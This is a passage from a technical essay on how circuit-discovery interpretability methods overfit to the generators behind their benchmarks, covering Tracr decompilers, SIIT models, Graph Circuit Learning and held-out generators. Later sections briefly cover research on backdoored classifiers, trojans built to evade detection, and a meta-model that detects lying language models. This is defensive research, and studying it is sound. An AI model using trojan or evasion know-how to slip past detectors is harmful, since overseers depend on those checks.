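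Limiting how many variants each team can have scored takes less computing than either, and it hardly hinders developers, because they can tune on practice models from the public generator. If each of 20 teams gets five variants a month, one set of 75 new models a month is enough, and this would take between one and four graphics cards. The supply of different circuits may run out before computing becomes a limit, since Tan and colleagues found only 23 unrelated groups among the models they kept. Practice models also let developers tune to patterns that all the generator's models share, and replacing the hidden models cannot correct for that.

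## Can a method overfit to the generator itself?

Suppose a developer publishes an edge AUROC of 0.94 for a new method. On new models from the same generator, the method averages 0.90. On ordinary language models it would average 0.70, if anyone had the answer keys to check. The total gap has two parts:

```
published − ordinary = (published − new models) + (new models − ordinary)
    0.94 − 0.70      =      (0.94 − 0.90)       +     (0.90 − 0.70)
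        0.24         =          0.04            +         0.20
```

Rotation measures and removes the first part, because the maintainers then publish 0.90 instead of 0.94. It does not change the second part, no matter how many rounds they run.

Some of the new method's fall of 0.20 may be because ordinary models are harder. If an untuned method fell from 0.95 to 0.80 on the same models, difficulty would explain about 0.15 of the new method's fall, and overfitting to the generator the other 0.05. This calculation requires known circuits, so it can't be done for language models, but it can be done for a second generator that has its own known circuits.

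### Learning to reverse Tracr

Tracr turns each RASP operation into weights by fixed rules, so a programmer could write a tool that applies the rules backwards. The tool would recover the program from every new Tracr model but would be useless on any other transformer. For that reason, Baker (2023) rejected this option in *Inverse Tracr* and trained a neural network instead, hoping it would generalise better. Researchers call such a network a meta-model because it takes another network's weights as input.

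Meta-models need a great many examples. Thurnherr and Riesen, in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, produced theirs by writing RASP programs at random:

1. Start with a pool of two variables, `tokens` and `indices`.
2. Pick a RASP function at random, favouring those that are common in hand-written programs. Fill in its inputs from the pool and add its result to the pool.
3. After a set number of steps, start removing variables from the pool once a function has used them. Most functions take several inputs and return one output, so the pool shrinks to a single variable, which becomes the program's output.

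They threw away programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or that took too long, and kept about 533,000, each with 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler is a transformer adapted from a speech recognition model. It reads each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece. They tested it on 1,000 more random programs, in two ways:

| Output of the decompiler | Sees the true program so far | Sees its own output so far |
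|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Gives the same answers as the original | 41% | 73% |

The right-hand column shows the realistic case, because nobody has the true program for an unknown model. The decompiler does better there on two measures, perhaps because its earlier output is part of its input, so it can generate later lines that fit the earlier ones.

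The 73% is less impressive than it looks. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same answers as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs. Baker, who also generated programs at random, found that they often return the same value for every input. A decompiler can match the outputs of such a program with a wrong program that returns the same value. Some of the exact matches may also be copies of training programs. About 5% of the sample had a duplicate with identical code, and a test program is more likely to have a duplicate among 533,000 training programs than among 10,000. Thurnherr and Riesen generated the test programs separately but don't describe removing those that duplicate training programs.

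The decompiler can use several regularities that come from the generator:

- An operation always becomes the same kind of block. For example, `select(indices, indices, <=)` always produces a triangular pattern in the attention head's weights, so the decompiler only has to recognise the triangle.
- Each variable has its own dimensions, so the non-zero entries of a matrix show which variables a component reads.
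- The elementwise functions come from a fixed list, so there are only so many lookup tables to tell apart.
- Some functions are more common than others, which helps the decompiler guess when the weights are ambiguous.

A simple test would show how much it depends on the first two. The test would multiply everything that components write to the residual stream by a random invertible matrix R, and everything they read from it by R⁻¹. Tracr models have no layer normalisation, so the two changes cancel and the model computes exactly what it did before, with the same circuit. ACDC would return the same edges as before, but the decompiler would receive dense matrices unlike any in its training set and would very probably fail. Thurnherr and Riesen list the density of ordinary trained weights as a main obstacle to using their method in practice.

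Baker compiled about 800,000 random programs with Tracr, at a rate that takes less than a day on one 12-thread machine. A meta-model trained on the results got 73% of program tokens right but fewer than 1% of whole programs. Baker also planned two sets of models with more natural weights. One would contain Tracr models compressed by a trained matrix, and the other would contain models trained from random weights to copy a Tracr model layer by layer. But the plan gives each set its own meta-model, which can show only whether a network can learn to read each kind of weights. Measuring overfitting to the generator would require training a meta-model on the compiled set and scoring it on the other two.

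The programs are also peculiar. One of Baker's examples counts, for each position, the positions whose index differs from the token there, and ranks these counts against each other. Thurnherr and Scheurer criticise both sets of random programs for not corresponding to realistic algorithms. A meta-model trained on them may have learned what both random programs and Tracr's weights look like.

Generating SIIT models currently takes too much compute for this kind of bulk training. At the low estimate of 3.75 GPU-hours per usable model, a training set of 533,000 would take about two million GPU-hours. This limit doesn't apply to a method that learns from a few dozen models.

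### Small changes to the generator

Two studies of image classifiers tested meta-models on networks that differed slightly from the ones they were trained on. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model on about 4,000 small classifiers, some of which had a backdoor that made them misclassify images containing a trigger pattern. It detected backdoors with over 99% accuracy when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. For other kinds of trigger, they report only "some success".

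*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) gives numbers for a similar drop. Atkinson took an existing image classifier, reset about a third of its weights, and retrained it to distinguish one ImageNet class, such as a breed of dog, from the other 999. Repeating this with random classes produced 60,000 networks. A meta-model then predicted the class from the retrained weights alone. On new networks made the same way, its top prediction was correct 71.3% of the time.

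Atkinson then made a few networks that recognised two classes instead of one, keeping the rest of the process the same. A good meta-model should have ranked these two classes first and second. Its top two guesses included at least one of them only 28.8% of the time, and both only 1.4% of the time. Chance would give 0.4% and almost zero, so the meta-model had learned something that carried over. But most of its accuracy depended on a seemingly minor detail of the generator, that each network recognised only one class. Testing only on new one-class networks would not have revealed this, because the score would have stayed near 71%.

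Another of Atkinson's tests helps explain the drop. He shuffled the neurons in some networks without moving their connections to match, which ruins a network's behaviour but keeps the overall statistics of its weights. The meta-model still predicted the original class far more often than chance, so its predictions depended partly on weight statistics, which can change when the training process does.

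Meta-models can work outside their training tasks. *Meta-Models* (2024) describes one that reads a language model's activations instead of its weights. After training on tasks such as identifying emotions and languages, it could also detect when a model was lying, and the approach worked across different families of models. The meta-model was trained on language models, so the result doesn't show that a method trained on toy transformers would transfer to them. But it suggests that training on varied tasks, with inputs that mean similar things in different models, can make a learned method less fragile.

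### A circuit predictor trained on 25 models

The graph network that Tan and colleagues built is the closest case to the concerns of circuit discovery. Most discovery methods start afresh on each model. Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) uses known circuits to learn what a circuit's edges have in common, and then looks for such edges in a new model:

1. It runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one. For each edge, it records what the edge carries in both runs, the activations behind it, and the gradients of the loss.
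2. It builds a second graph in which every edge of the model becomes a node. Two nodes are linked if one edge leads into a component and the other leads out of it.
3. A graph neural network updates each node with information from its neighbours, a process known as message passing.
4. The network combines the results over all positions and prompts and gives each edge a score.

Tan and colleagues trained GCL on 25 models and tested it on 16 that passed none of their tests for relatedness to the first 25. The median edge AUROC was 0.946. When they retrained it without message passing, so that the network had to judge every edge by itself, the median was 0.926. The difference is larger if each method may return only as many edges as the true circuit has:

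| Method | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.381 | 0.300 |

GCL can't have done this by repeating circuits from its training set, because the largest circuit it trained on had 27 edges and the largest in the test set had 66. It evidently learned something general about this generator's circuits. However, even after training on the known circuits of 25 models, it picked fewer correct edges than three methods that don't learn from other models. Training on the generator's answers therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, at least with so few models.

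Whether GCL's knowledge would carry over to other models depends on what message passing contributes. Tan and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that edges interact. If removing a set of edges S changes the model's score by δ(S), the interaction between two edges is:

```
interaction(e1, e2) = δ(e1 and e2) − δ(e1) − δ(e2)
```

When either of two edges is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing. Removing both might lower the score by 1, which gives an interaction of size 1. A network that compares edges could learn to spot such pairs, which would also help on language models.

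Message passing could also help GCL learn patterns specific to Tracr. In a Tracr program, exactly one component writes each variable. GCL might learn that once it has found one likely source for a head's input, the other candidates are probably outside the circuit. That rule would help on every new model that follows a Tracr circuit. In GPT-2 small, where several name mover heads do the same job, it would exclude correct heads. Tan and colleagues say that their comparison does not establish why message passing helps. Results on the 16 test models can't establish this either, because message passing would improve them under either explanation.

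All 41 models in the study have circuits from Tracr and weights from SIIT, and none has normalisation layers. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting. An easy first step beyond it would be to run GCL on InterpBench's two IOI models, which Tan and colleagues excluded because their circuits don't come from RASP programs.

### Tuning to a by-product of training

Developers can overfit a method to a generator without training anything on the generator's answers. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their SIIT models. They suspect the gradients are small because they trained the models until the models were perfect on both kinds of swap, and that the small gradients may explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse than ACDC.

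In a classification task, if the model gives the right answer a probability of p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that answer's logit is p − 1. The gradient is −0.1 at p = 0.9 and −0.0001 at p = 0.9999, a thousand times smaller in magnitude.

Small gradients hurt subnetwork probing more than EAP. EAP only ranks edges, so its edge AUROC would not change if all gradients shrank by the same factor, but it suffers if they shrink unevenly or if rounding errors swamp them. Subnetwork probing weighs the gradient against a fixed penalty for each component it keeps. If the penalty's gradient favors removing a head with a strength of 0.01 and the loss gradient favors keeping it with a strength of 0.0001, the method will start removing a head that the model needs. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, probably because it also measures gradients partway to the corrupted input, where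 the model's output is less confident.

A developer who sees subnetwork probing fail on InterpBench might, in good faith, divide the penalty by 100. The score would rise and stay up on every new SIIT model, so rotation would confirm the improvement each time. But on a language model with ordinary gradients, the penalty would be far too weak, and the method would keep too much of the model.

The evidence that small gradients affected the 2024 ranking is weak because it rests on manual inspection. One could test this without training any models by dividing the weights of the final output layer by ten and rerunning the methods. The division leaves every answer and circuit label unchanged but makes the model less confident. With two possible answers, a probability of 0.9999 becomes about 0.72, and the gradient grows in magnitude from −0.0001 to −0.28. If EAP and subnetwork probing then performed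 as well as ACDC, the original ranking would partly reflect how long Gupta and colleagues had trained their models.

The second by-product favours some methods. SIIT trains a model so that swapping the activations of components outside the circuit has little effect on its output. ACDC tests edges with almost the same swap, so this training makes the circuit easier for ACDC to distinguish. In 15 of the first 16 models, a single threshold on the components' effects would separate the circuit from the rest, but no threshold does this for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. ACDC's lead over other methods may therefore be larger on SIIT models than on ordinary ones.

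Using the same intervention as the training gives a method an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. On one of the 16 models (case 33), Gupta and colleagues found that every other method except EAP beat ACDC, and they don't know why. In *MIB*, exact edge patching also relied on swaps, yet it scored worse than random on an SIIT model. Because the advantage still exists, a benchmark should include some models whose labels come from elsewhere.

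### Adding generators and holding some out

One remedy is to vary the training recipe. Maintainers could stop training at different accuracies, change the strictness weight, rescale the outputs as described above, or mix the dimensions of the residual stream with a random matrix. The last two take almost no compute. A method can't rely on tiny gradients if only half of the models have them. But this only removes patterns that somebody has thought to vary. Every model would still follow a RASP program, and SIIT would still define its circuit by swaps.

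Switching to a different generator changes more, including how the algorithm is chosen. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces a restricted transformer that learns a task by ordinary gradient descent and that software can then convert automatically into a Python program. Training finds the algorithm, so nobody chooses it in advance, and the Python program shows what it is. Friedman and colleagues report that these models perform about as well as standard transformers of similar size, and they used ordinary code analysis tools to identify the circuits for parts of a task.

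*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) built on this with the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a growing list of single numbers, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. During training, the selection of what each component reads gradually becomes all-or-nothing. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy from the previous position", and searched for a formula that fits each MLP. Training under different architectural restrictions produced different programs for the same task, which would be a useful source of variety.

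Neither generator's answer key is as good as it first seems. In the Discrete Transformer, the formulas come from fitting data, and Zhang and colleagues set aside heads that match no pattern after finding that these heads don't affect the program's logic. Other interpretability methods would therefore be tested against a key that an interpretability method produced. Both designs also resemble Tracr more than a language model does, because they borrow RASP's division of labour between attention and MLPs and keep variables separate instead of letting them overlap. A method that depends on separate variables could do well on Tracr and both of these generators and still fail on GPT-2 small.

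With several generators, maintainers can hold out a whole generator and let developers tune on the rest. Suppose they get these average scores:

| | Generator A (open) | Generator B (open) | Generator C (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Untuned reference method | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The new method's score falls by 0.11 on generator C and the reference's by 0.03, so about 0.08 looks like overfitting to A and B. But this estimate comes from only one held-out generator. If the true figure varies between generators with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error from using only C is 0.05, even with 1,000 models. Three held-out generators would reduce it to about 0.03.

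A held-out generator also becomes less useful as a test over time. Once developers have seen scores on models from generator C, they can tune to it as they did to A and B. Maintainers would then need a generator D. A new model takes some hours of computing, but a new generator takes a research project. Tracr, SIIT and the Discrete Transformer each took a team of researchers and resulted in a paper.

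Maintainers could also build models to defeat a particular method. Competitions to detect backdoors, or trojans, provide a precedent. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses these competitions to test a simple classifier based only on model weights. One of them, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, used trojans designed to evade detection. Another, the US government's TrojAI programme, has run more than 16 rounds, so organisers can evidently keep producing new sets of models for years.

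For circuit discovery, an extra loss during SIIT could flatten the gradients along circuit edges and enlarge them along others. EAP would then rank the edges in the wrong order, but ablations would still confirm the labels. Another trap is a spare head whose output looks like the answer but which no later component uses. Gemini failed on components much like this in Llama-3-8B, so this trap would resemble something in real models.

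Models of this kind show what can fool a method. They provide little evidence of how often it goes wrong on ordinarily trained models, which aren't built to fool it. Scores on them are also hard to compare across methods, since a trap for EAP may not affect ACDC. And a developer can patch a method against one trap without making it better at finding circuits in general.

### What one generator is still good for

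A fixed generator can still support a fair comparison on the kind of models it produces. If every developer can make unlimited practice models and the maintainers score every method on the same new models, the winning method is better at finding circuits in models of that kind. Such comparisons help developers catch bugs, check that a change to a method does what they intended, and learn which methods cope with a known difficulty, such as a larger graph.

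Comparing methods is fair only if they have had similar chances to adapt to the generator. GCL was trained on 25 of the generator's answer keys, while the standard version of ACDC used none. If GCL had scored higher, its lead might have come only from that training. Benchmark organizers could list methods trained on the generator's answer keys separately and ask developers to report how many practice models they used for tuning.

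Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend using compiled models to test interpretability methods but not to develop them. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because a developer who changes a method after seeing its test score is using the test for development. The more realistic SIIT models are a better basis for development, but a higher score on them shows improvement only on SIIT models until the result is confirmed on another kind of model.
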